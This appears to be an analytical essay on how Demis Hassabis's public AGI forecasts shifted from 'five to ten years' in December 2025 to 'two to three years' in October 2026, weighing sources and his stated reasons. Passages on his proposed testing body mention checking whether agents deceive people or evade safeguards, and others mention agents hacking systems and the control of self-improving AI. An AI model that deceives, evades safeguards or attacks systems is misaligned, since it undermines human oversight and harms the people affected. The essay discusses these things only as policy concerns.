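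The difficulty has a lot to do with how models improve at mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a checker scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The checker can be a set of automatic tests for a program, or the known answer to a mathematics problem, or software that verifies each step of a proof. A new scientific question has no such checker, and scientists may need years to find out whether it was worth asking. That is too slow for a training run that has to score millions of attempts.

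Human experts could score the questions instead. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, argued in the Bangalore discussion that this tends to produce average taste, because it rewards whatever most people approve of. He suggested making a model the apprentice of one great scientist, who would correct it constantly, much as a supervisor teaches a doctoral student. Hassabis agreed that students learn taste partly from their professors, but said they must also develop it through research. He thought machines would need to run their own experiments. He called taste "a little bit mysterious" and said it was probably the hardest part of science for a machine to imitate.

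The other gaps he identified at least give engineers some idea of what to try to build. For this one he had a test but no method, so it is hard to see how he could predict with any confidence when it would be closed.

### New Delhi

In mid-February Hassabis was in India for the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in New Delhi. On three consecutive days he gave three different descriptions of how far away AGI was.

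On Tuesday 17 February, Hassabis told students and staff at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore that an AI that could pass the Einstein test was "still a few years away". The next day, at the summit, he said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". Panda has the fullest quotation but dates the speech to Tuesday. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) and Mathrubhumi both date it to Wednesday, which is consistent with his being in Bangalore on Tuesday. Panda also writes that Hassabis suggested AGI could arrive by the end of the decade, but five years from the speech would be February 2031.

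On Thursday 19 February he gave a short keynote at the same summit. This time he said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). Outlook Business' press report, *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*, has the same words, so a transcription error is unlikely. Digital Watch's summary of the speech changes his "maybe" to "likely", which makes the forecast sound more certain than he did.

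| When | Where | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | "5 to 10 years" | Axios |
| 16 December 2025 (publication) | Google DeepMind podcast | "5 to 10 years" | Versolexis |
| 15 January 2026 (publication) | The Tech Download | Still five to ten years | The Tech Download |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos, with Amodei | "Five to 10 years" | World Economic Forum |
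| 29 January 2026 (publication) | Davos, with Kantrowitz | "Five to ten years" | Kantrowitz |
| 17 February 2026 | Bangalore | "Still a few years away" | IISc |
| 18 February 2026 | New Delhi | "Maybe in the next five to eight years" | Panda |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi | "Maybe within the next five years" | Digital Watch |

Hassabis gave similar reasons for his forecast on both days in New Delhi. He called the present a "threshold moment". On Wednesday he pointed to "more autonomous, agentic AI systems" and said the world was beginning to see what they could do. On Thursday he said foundation models were becoming more capable "almost week by week". These are reasons to think AGI is fairly near, but he did not explain why he had shortened the far end of his range from ten years to eight.

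His list of missing abilities had not shrunk either. Asked on Wednesday whether current systems matched human intelligence, he replied, "I don't think we are there yet," according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. He then named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, the same three that TeamDay lists from the Axios interview eleven weeks earlier. In Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, he asked for systems that learn from experience and plan over years, much as he had in Davos. He still expected to build AGI by combining foundation models with reinforcement learning and planning.

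The rise of agents could justify lowering the far end of the range from ten years to eight. A wait of nine or ten years becomes likely mainly if one of the gaps proves very hard to close, and systems that were starting to plan and act with less supervision would reduce that concern about planning. Hassabis did not make this argument himself, so it is only a guess at his thinking. The earliest date in his range had not moved closer. Five years from the Axios interview was December 2030, and five years from the Wednesday speech was February 2031.

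Thursday's estimate of "within five years" is harder to interpret because, taken literally, it puts AGI before the earliest date he had given on Wednesday. He introduced both estimates with nearly the same sentence about a threshold moment and AGI on the horizon, so he was probably repeating a prepared line and gave the number more loosely the second time. "Within five years" may also have been closer to his real view, since he had agreed in Davos that he still stood by roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. Wednesday's five to eight years is the better figure to compare with his earlier forecasts because it gives both an earliest and a latest date.

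## April to June 2026: around 2030, and perhaps 2029

In the spring of 2026 Hassabis mostly stopped giving ranges of years and began to name a date. The change was already under way in his interview with Harry Stebbings, host of the technology investing podcast 20VC. The episode, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), is dated 7 April. When Stebbings asked how close AGI was, Hassabis said he had a probability distribution, with "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years, according to the transcript from Versolexis.

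This forecast was close to what he had said on the Thursday in New Delhi, and sooner than the five to eight years he had given on the Wednesday. A more exact comparison is hard because "a very good chance" could mean 60% or 90%.

Stebbings then asked two questions at once, whether AGI was closer than Hassabis had thought and whether his view had changed over time. Hassabis answered "Not really" and added that the founders' 20-year estimate from 2010 was "pretty much on track". A second transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, has the same words. The summary above it refers to his "consistent timeline", but in the interview he used the word "consistent" about his definition of AGI.

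Hassabis was right that his forecast had changed little since 2010, or since July 2025, when he gave even odds for 2030. But in late January 2026 he was still telling interviewers that AGI was five to ten years away, and nobody who had heard only that range would have expected him to say "within five years" ten weeks later.

Hassabis named computing power as the main bottleneck. Labs need it both to train larger models and to run experiments. A new training method may help a small model but not a large one, so researchers have to test it at a reasonable scale before adding it to the main system. "The cloud is our workbench," he said. A lab with many good researchers can therefore have more ideas than it has chips to test them on.

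Despite his forecast, Hassabis told Stebbings that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the present and the coming year, but still badly underrated over about ten years.

Later that month he spoke to founders at Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, published on 29 April, he advised anyone starting a company based on difficult science or engineering to expect AGI to arrive partway through the work. His own forecast for AGI was "like 2030 or something like this". He said he had not yet seen an AI system make a "massive discovery", and guessed that AI might be a couple of years from solving something like the Riemann hypothesis.

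### The foothills of the singularity

Google held the keynote of its 2026 developer conference on 19 May (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). Hassabis spoke last, after more than two hours of product announcements. He said AGI was "now on the horizon" and that people looking back would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Some of the audience gasped, according to *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026).

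He had planned the line. A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that "we debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his thinking on AGI.

"Singularity" usually means something more dramatic than AGI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment machines begin to speed up their own evolution, and was still quoting Hassabis's remark in August. Hassabis uses the word for the period around the arrival of AGI. Bonifield (2026), in *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?*, points out that his usage differs from the meaning readers know from Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the writers most associated with the idea.

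By his own definition, the remark meant that the world was in the early stages of the approach to AGI, but it included no date. Bonifield also recalls a Bloomberg interview a few months earlier, in which Hassabis equated the singularity with "a full AGI arriving" and said "we're nowhere near that". In that interview he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Although his tone had changed a great deal by May, his central date had hardly changed.

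He gave that date several times during the week of the conference. At Stanford, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked what he had meant by the line. Hassabis replied that AGI was only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", according to the automatic transcript McDowell published. Here "20, 30" means the year 2030, not 20 or 30 years. Stanford published the talk on 18 June, but Levin says in it that the keynote was "earlier this week", so Hassabis made the forecast in May.

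In Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions*, published on 22 May 2026, Hassabis said of AGI, "2030 is when I expect it to arrive," and again allowed a year either way. Fast Company Middle East also carried the interview.

On 26 May Axios reported that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. Some readers overstated the change. Campus Technology's *Google Moves AI Agents into the Mainstream* (2026) described 2029 as earlier than his previous estimate of 2030, but 2030 was still his central date and 2029 only the early end of his range. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps up on AGI*, called it an earlier timeline than Hassabis had ever talked about, but his "three to five years" of January 2025 had allowed for AGI as early as January 2028.

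Hassabis kept to the forecast into the summer. On 24 June, the Israeli journalist וולמן (2026) reported in *מנכ"ל גוגל דיפמיינד* that Hassabis expected human-level AI by the end of the decade.

| When | Where | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 (publication) | 20VC | "A very good chance" within five years | Versolexis |
| 29 April 2026 (publication) | Y Combinator | "Like 2030 or something like this" | Y Combinator |
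| Week of 19 May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | McDowell |
| 22 May 2026 (publication) | Fast Company | 2030, plus or minus a year | Fast Company |
| 26 May 2026 (publication) | Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Axios |
| 24 June 2026 (publication) | ynet | By the end of the decade | וולמן |

The late end of Hassabis's forecast had moved the most. His range had run to 2036 in January and to 2034 in New Delhi, but 2030 "plus or minus a year" ended in 2031. He had been giving even odds for 2030 since the previous summer, so the main change was that he had dropped the later dates.

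### The reasons he gave

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation of the year for his forecast in May, and agents were his main reason. "We can see agents really happening now," he told Axios, and he asked people to imagine how useful they would be in another year. At Stanford he added tool use, which lets an agent do more than produce text. The model writes a command for another program, such as a search engine or a code editor, and uses the result to choose its next step. If its code fails a test, it can use the error message to revise the code. Hassabis said that during 2026 this had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows", though it was still early.

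Hassabis's own example was the little video games he had been staying up late to make with AI, which would once have taken him many months. Google gave a larger example at the conference, where it showed its coding product Antigravity 2.0 building a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000. Albergotti estimates that this would previously have taken teams of engineers months.

Agents matter to his forecast because, as he told Y Combinator, AGI has to solve problems actively, and so "agents are that path". He considers DeepMind's Atari programs and AlphaGo agents too, but they played games with fixed rules. An agent that can finish office work is evidence that the same approach also works in messier settings.

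This evidence is limited, and Hassabis pointed out some of the limits himself. He told Fast Company Middle East that OpenClaw, the best-known agent of the time, was too insecure for "any real work", and that he didn't use it for his own work because it might leak everything. Google's more restricted agent, Gemini Spark, was going first to subscribers paying $100 a month. He guessed that adapting it for ordinary people would take the rest of the year.

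He also said at Stanford that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had already arrived and were coming together. He did not list them there. He told Albergotti that week that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. In April he had told Stebbings that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas, giving video models and Genie's interactive worlds as examples.

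Agents may have surprised him as well. In the April interview he worried about keeping AI under control "in a year or two's time when they become more agentic". In May he said that agents had started to work. The April question was about safety, so he may have meant more independent systems, and the two remarks don't prove that he changed his mind in six weeks.

Video models were part of his case too. He told Albergotti that AI systems, which now plan in text, might one day plan in pictures, as people sometimes do. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, was already testing models that simulate dangerous situations before a car encounters them.

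Hassabis believes commercial competition has brought AGI closer, though he did not give this as a reason for his new date. He said at Stanford that, with a magic wand, he would have had the best scientists build AGI together in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would have checked each step, and AGI might have taken ten years longer. This became impossible when companies found that chatbots were a product they could improve with engineering and money, and began to race.

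Axios gives the remaining reason in its own words, attributing his forecast to "growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path". His remarks to Y Combinator show roughly what this meant. He was "pretty sure" that the main methods behind current models would be part of AGI, and could not see the field deciding in a couple of years that they had been a dead end. If it did, researchers would have to start again with other methods, which could easily take more than a decade. Someone who stops believing in that outcome should bring the late end of their forecast forward more than the middle, and his forecast changed in roughly that way.

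However, his list of missing abilities was the same in April as in the winter. He still put the chance that AGI needed one or two more big ideas at about 50%, much as he had in July 2025. That makes "plus or minus a year" look too narrow. If such ideas arrive at random, once or twice a decade on average, the chance that none arrives between May 2026 and the end of 2031 is 57% at the slower rate and 33% at the faster one. There is only an even chance that AGI needs a new idea, so the chance that it misses his range for this reason alone is half that, between 16% and 29%. The true figure would be higher, since a lab also needs time to build on a new idea, and AGI might need two.

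Hassabis may expect ideas to come faster than they used to, since more people are looking for them, with better tools. Or he may have meant "plus or minus a year" loosely, as most people would in conversation, in which case it is weak evidence of how likely he thought 2033 was.

### Soft and recursive self-improvement

If AI speeds up AI research, past progress is a poor guide to what comes next. Hassabis told Axios that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems materially speed up their own development. He expected it to make research clearly faster, but also to bring risks. It had not happened yet, and so far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

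An engineer might want to know whether a new way of choosing training data would improve a model. The engineer picks the experiment, and an agent writes the code, fixes the errors and starts the run. The engineer reads the results and decides what to try next. The AI has helped improve AI, but a person is still directing the work.

The work the agent does not do limits the gain. Suppose the project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts the coding to half a week and the whole project to five and a half weeks, making the lab less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would leave five weeks of other work, much of which might be spent waiting for chips, the bottleneck Hassabis had described to Stebbings.

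In recursive self-improvement, the AI would take over the other parts too, including the choice of experiments. A better model would then be a better researcher and build its successor sooner. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5. Any number of models would take less than three years in total, so in theory the lab could keep building them without limit in that time. This is why people who expect this kind of feedback talk about a singularity. Real labs would run into limits long before that, because every model needs chips, electricity and time to train.

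Hassabis's distinction depends on whether the systems are improving without people in charge, but there is no sharp line between the two kinds of self-improvement. An engineer who accepts nearly everything an agent proposes is directing the work only in name, and a lab could drift from one kind to the other without anyone choosing to. Axios' description also depends on how one reads the word "materially". A generous reading might already include coding agents that make engineers much faster.

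He had described the soft kind in April without using the name. He told Stebbings that the three or four leading labs were pulling away from the rest partly because their coding and mathematics tools helped them build the next generation of models. In the same answer he said it was getting harder to "eke out the same gains from just the same ideas". Some of the speed gained from the tools therefore only offsets that difficulty.

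Hassabis did not say whether his date of 2030 assumed recursive self-improvement. He thought it had not begun, and in Davos he had been unsure whether it could work without people, so he was probably counting mainly on engineers with better tools. If the labs did achieve it, that would be a reason to expect AGI earlier than he said.

### A deliberate provocation

Hassabis hoped his words at the conference would make governments, economists and the public prepare. "This is partly why I use some of the terms I used," he told Axios, calling them "a little bit provocative". At Stanford he said that "society needs to hear that", because there was not long to get ready.

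He was most frustrated with economists, who he said responded to his questions about AI by wondering where it was in the GDP figures. He expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, and multiplies the two to get a hundredfold effect. He thought a world without scarcity would need a new kind of economics, and that someone should already be working on it.

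Hassabis treated the agents of the coming year as "a practice run" for AGI. In April, Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had caught businesses and governments unprepared, and Hassabis called it "probably a good warning shot across the bow". He wanted safety work to speed up, welcomed talk of a US government order requiring tests before companies release new models, and said he was discussing safety measures with the heads of other labs.

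A listener might fairly discount Hassabis's forecast, because a speaker who wants to alarm people has a reason to pick an early date. He also had a commercial interest. He made the remark at a Google product event built around agents, and Campus Technology notes that Google is among the companies with the most at stake in them. Parekh thought it was an opportunistic effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose latest models had been getting the attention. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" in public, and that raising money might be one of their motives. The same suspicion can apply to him, since Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, had announced $2.1 billion in new funding the week before the conference.

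There is a good case that his forecast still stands despite this. He admitted to using provocative terms, but the date was not one of them. Three weeks before the keynote, he had told the founders at Y Combinator "like 2030" as practical advice on planning a company. A year before the keynote, at the same conference, he had chosen "just after" 2030, and Axios had summed up his and Brin's answers as "around 2030". His language became much stronger between the two conferences, but the date stayed about the same.

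Hassabis's wish to warn people was not new either. He complained in February 2025 that economists were not thinking enough about AGI, a month before he lengthened his public estimate, and he complained again that December without shortening it. If he meant his forecasts to create urgency, lengthening his estimate worked against that aim. A motive he had all along cannot by itself explain why his estimate lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, though the motive may have grown stronger as the models improved.

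Someone who really expected AGI in about four years, and thought it would change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, would also want governments to hurry. Hassabis's wish to provoke is therefore weak evidence that he did not believe his own date.

The commercial motive is harder to dismiss, because Google gains if customers and investors think AGI is near. But Google had the same incentive in 2025, when Hassabis was giving longer estimates than his rivals. It is reasonable to take 2030 as his honest central guess and to ignore the word "singularity" when judging how close he thought AGI was. Whether 2030 was a good guess depends mostly on the agents and on the ideas he thought might still be missing.

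## July to October 2026: from "a few short years" to two to three

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The forecast appeared in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay in which he asked the United States to create a body for testing the most powerful AI models. He defined AGI as he always had and gave no date for its arrival.

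"A few short years" is close to what Hassabis had said at Stanford in May, when he forecast AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* also reported that forecast. The word "short" adds urgency, but it is too vague to show that his forecast had changed since the spring.

Hassabis wrote the essay in grand terms, comparing AGI with the discovery of fire and saying that people had "found a way to make sand think", since chips are made of silicon. But he also wrote that nobody knew for sure what would happen next and that even the experts disagreed, a line The Decoder put in its headline. That is hard to reconcile with a one-year margin of error, so in this respect the essay was more cautious than the statement at Stanford.

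### A body to test frontier models

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency. AI companies would pay for most of the new body too, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

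The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from. At first, labs would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and check whether agents deceived people or tried to get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, the United States could require every frontier model to pass them before going on sale there. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

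Labs would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to develop private ones as soon as it could. A lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, and a pass is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. He suggested replacing outdated tests about every three months at first.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the proposed watchdog could be running "before year-end". He had already briefed the Trump administration and the heads of other labs. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

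He also told Axios that within 18 months, serious hacking abilities and even graver biological and nuclear ones could be available in open-source models that no government could control. That means by January 2028, well before the AGI date he had given in May, so his case for testing would hold even if AGI arrived ten years later than he forecast.

Hassabis asked labs to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, but his proposed tests apply to models that are about to reach customers. This leaves a gap that matters a good deal if AGI is as close as he thinks. The essay warns that people will need to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". A lab would use such a system to build its successor months before selling either one, so a test 30 days before release would come after most of that work was done.

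The new body could also affect the forecast, because Hassabis wrote that it might coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough. He had said at Stanford that building AGI in a single careful scientific project might have taken ten years longer, so he thinks the speed of the race makes a large difference to the date. He presumably meant "a few short years" to apply if the race continues, though he did not say so.

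### The "two to five years" from Cannes

Three weeks before the essay, Albergotti interviewed Hassabis on stage at the Cannes Lions advertising festival for the news site Semafor. The newsletter The AI Corner summarized the interview under the headline *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*.

None of the Hassabis quotations in the newsletter contains the range of two to three years. In the opening sentence, the writer says only that Hassabis expects AGI in "years, rather than decades". The writer was also imprecise about another number, quoting Hassabis as saying that biological and nuclear risks might come "maybe in the next couple of years" but writing "two to three years" in the heading above the quotation.

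A range of two to five years from June 2026 would run from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The later date is consistent with what he said in May, while the earlier one is about six months before the start of 2029. If Hassabis did give this range, his forecast had begun to shorten four months before the October profile, but a newsletter headline is not enough evidence to establish that.

The newsletter's quotations from Hassabis on what AGI would need mostly repeat points he had made in the winter about understanding the physical world and planning with simulations. He also brought up the Einstein test again, this time with a 1901 cutoff.

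### Trouble at Google DeepMind

Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026) was mostly about Google's competition for AI researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic. Google's shares fell as much as 7% on the Monday before the article appeared. "We win our fair share of the top talent," Hassabis told Albergotti, and he said Google had by far the broadest group of researchers of any lab.

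In August, however, Fortune (2026) published an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where engineers work. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining in the competition for AI researchers while Google DeepMind was losing ground.

Google was also late with its main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. It had presented the model at its developer conference in May and promised to release it in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google had missed three deadlines by early August. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

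Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on not giving coding enough priority. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT while rivals worked on coding and agents. Those rivals then built products for ordinary office work on top of their coding tools. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in both areas and said its teams were working on them.

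Employees were also tired. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes another employee as saying, "We're behind." Some staff were angry about an April deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against it, and a group in London began trying to form a union.

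Sergey Brin, who had returned from retirement to work on AI, told hundreds of DeepMind employees at a meeting in April that the lab had to move faster, according to a source in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Some employees compared Hassabis unfavourably with Brin. One engineer told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited the one in California.

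### A new job

Google announced on 5 August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as senior vice president. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) explained the changes in two messages to staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

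Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. He recalled the line about the foothills of the singularity and said Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company.

Hassabis told staff he felt that AGI was "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right. He presented this as a reason for changing jobs, saying that "with this backdrop" he had decided to hand over his daily duties and concentrate on the big picture. He also wanted to spend more time on Isomorphic, where he said progress was extremely rapid.

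Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) gave a different account of the move, describing an organisation struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day with three well-known colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

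DeepMind's London staff were unsure whether Hassabis's new job was a promotion. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in California, and one said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied the shift and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Google could have given Hassabis the new job because it was unhappy with the lab's results, and he could still have been glad to stop managing it.

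Neither explanation accounts for why his forecast became shorter. The new number appeared eleven weeks after the new job, but only the timing links the two. A scientist without a product to ship may be able to speak more freely, but someone in his old post also had reasons to talk up AGI.

Hassabis gave his forecast of two to three years in October 2026, after Google had spent the summer catching up with its rivals, so simple pride in Gemini is an unlikely explanation for it. When he gave the longer forecast of five to ten years in December 2025, Gemini 3 had just overtaken those rivals and OpenAI had declared an emergency. The timing does not rule out a commercial motive, because a sceptic could argue that a company that has fallen behind has more need of exciting predictions.

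In May, Hassabis had thought AGI was close mainly because of agents, the area where his own lab was weakest. Much of the progress that impressed him may therefore have come from competitors. His forecast is about when anyone builds AGI, so it could shorten even if his lab was losing ground.

### The October profile

At an AI summit in Dublin on Wednesday 14 October, Hassabis described a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked other systems as "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said that current systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, but that bigger attacks could come within a year or two if security did not improve.

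His new AGI forecast came out a week later, in a profile by Ben Cohen for the Wall Street Journal's magazine. Hunt (2026) reported it on 21 October in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. The magazine had chosen Hassabis as its technology innovator of the year, one of seven award winners, and was about to hold a ceremony in New York, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet The Paper.

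| When | Where | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2026 | Essay | "Probably only a few short years away" | Hassabis |
| 5 August 2026 | Message to staff | "Close at hand" | Pichai and Hassabis |
| 21 October 2026 (reported) | Wall Street Journal profile | Two to three years | Kanchwala |

He told Cohen "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Reports differ on how firmly he made the forecast. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, opens with a line in quotation marks saying that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years. Hunt writes that it "may" arrive in that time, as does the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *«Це вже скоро»*, which has some of the longest quotations from the profile.

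Someone who says AGI "may" arrive in two to three years might give it a 30% chance, while someone who says it "will" should be nearly certain. The "may" wording is more likely to be accurate, because more reports support it and Hassabis had hedged nearly every earlier forecast with "maybe" or "probably". In July 2025 he gave 50% odds for 2030, and a similar figure for 2029 would have made the October forecast much easier to interpret.

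The forecast's starting date is also uncertain. Magazine profiles often take weeks to prepare, so Hassabis may have spoken to Cohen in September or earlier. Counted from publication, two to three years means October 2028 to October 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) rounds this to 2028 or 2029, which is fair, although its headline mentions only 2028.

### What he said about his reasons

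Hassabis explained his forecast much less fully in October than in May. The Paper quotes him on the definition of AGI, on regulation and on what he would do with such a system, but not on why he now expected it sooner. The passages that InternetUA translates are mostly about biology and physics.

Forecasters use "updating" to mean changing an estimate in response to new evidence, so the word suggests that he was probably reacting to things he had seen, rather than simply deciding to sound more urgent. He did not say what they were. The rest of the sentence is slightly odd as a description of good forecasting, because new evidence should, on average, move a well-judged estimate later about as much as earlier. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction has probably been underestimating something, and may need a larger revision than the latest one.

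The Paper says the new forecast was based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, but it quotes nothing from Hassabis to support this. As evidence of the progress, it cites Isomorphic's new funding in May and the company's plan to apply by the end of 2026 to test its first drug in people. It also cites a February technical report in which Isomorphic said its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a small molecule fits a protein in the hardest cases.

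These are poor reasons to expect AGI sooner. A system that predicts how molecules fit together cannot plan a project or hold a conversation, and the funding shows only what investors believe. AlphaFold 2 was a bigger scientific success, yet five years later Hassabis still thought AGI was five to ten years away. News from February and May also cannot easily explain a change that came between May and October. Hassabis was saying five to eight years by the time Isomorphic published its report in February, and he said 2030 in the week after the funding.

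Hassabis believes in Isomorphic, and he told staff in August that curing diseases such as cancer would be the best way for AI to prove its value. The Paper may have turned this statement about AI's purpose into a forecast of when AGI will come. The outlet made other mistakes about him, including calling him DeepMind's chief executive eleven weeks after he had left that post.

One remark in the profile comes closer to an explanation. InternetUA reports that Hassabis, talking about biology, compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then make a sudden leap, as he had seen happen with Pong. If he expects AGI to arrive the same way, he could infer little about how far off it is from the weaknesses of current machines. He didn't draw that conclusion in the quoted passage, though, and many projects that improve slowly never speed up.

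High test scores probably did not persuade him, because according to 程 he still regarded them as progress on narrow tasks. 程 notes that a competitor's AGI had supposedly arrived the month before, and that Hassabis must mean something different by the term.

He also told Cohen that regulating a technology people do not yet fully understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would be worse than none. This is compatible with his July call for a body with the power to keep models off the American market, because that plan began with voluntary tests and made them compulsory only after they had been shown to work. But his forecast makes that order harder to keep. If AGI could come as early as October 2028, a testing body that opened at the end of 2026 would have less than two years to complete its voluntary stage.

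### Three to five years, or five to ten

Reports of the October forecast differ on which earlier forecast it replaced. Hunt, The Paper and InternetUA write that Hassabis had previously said three to five years. Articles that compare it with his interviews from the previous winter give five to ten years. 程 gives both ranges and says Hassabis moved from the longer to the shorter at the beginning of 2026.

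Hassabis gave a forecast of five to ten years many times between March 2025 and January 2026, so it is easy to trace. Some outlets made the range sound longer than it was. 程 reports him as saying at least five to ten years, and heise online wrote "at the earliest" above its report of his interview in Davos. He had offered five years as the near end of a range, but "at the earliest" suggests that he had ruled out anything sooner and was doubtful about ten.

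The origin of "three to five years" is less obvious. He did say those words to Kantrowitz in January 2025, but the October reports refer to something more recent. The best clue is in The Paper, which says that in his Stanford conversation he narrowed the range to three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. He actually said 2030, plus or minus a year. That means 2029 to 2031, which is three to five years from 2026. Someone seems to have turned his date into a range and then added his margin of error a second time.

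The conversion is reasonable. Axios made a similar one in May, when it wrote that Hassabis thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. Three outlets in three languages printed "three to five" within two days of each other, so they probably all took it from Cohen's profile. The figure may be Hassabis's own summary of his view in the spring.

程 is wrong only about the timing. Hassabis's forecast was not close to three to five years until he began naming 2030 in the spring. The baseline for the change over the summer is therefore three to five years, and the baseline for the change since the previous December is five to ten.

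## How far the forecast moved in calendar dates

The Paper put two ranges in the headline of its October report, "three to five years" and "two to three years". Comparing them directly exaggerates the change, because each is measured from a different date. A forecaster who says "seven years" in December 2025 and "six years" in December 2026 has not changed the forecast.

Hassabis told Axios on 4 December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, which meant between December 2030 and December 2035. The midpoint of that range is June 2033, 90 months after he spoke. Hassabis never named that date, and the midpoint is useful only for comparing one range with another.

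| When | Estimate | Earliest | Latest | Midpoint | Wait until midpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 | December 2035 | June 2033 | 90 months | Axios |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | February 2031 | February 2034 | August 2032 | 78 months | Panda |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 | 2031 | Mid-2030 | About 50 months | McDowell |
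| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 | October 2029 | April 2029 | 30 months | Kanchwala |

The May estimate needs no conversion because Hassabis gave a year. The October dates count from publication.

### Elapsed time and revision

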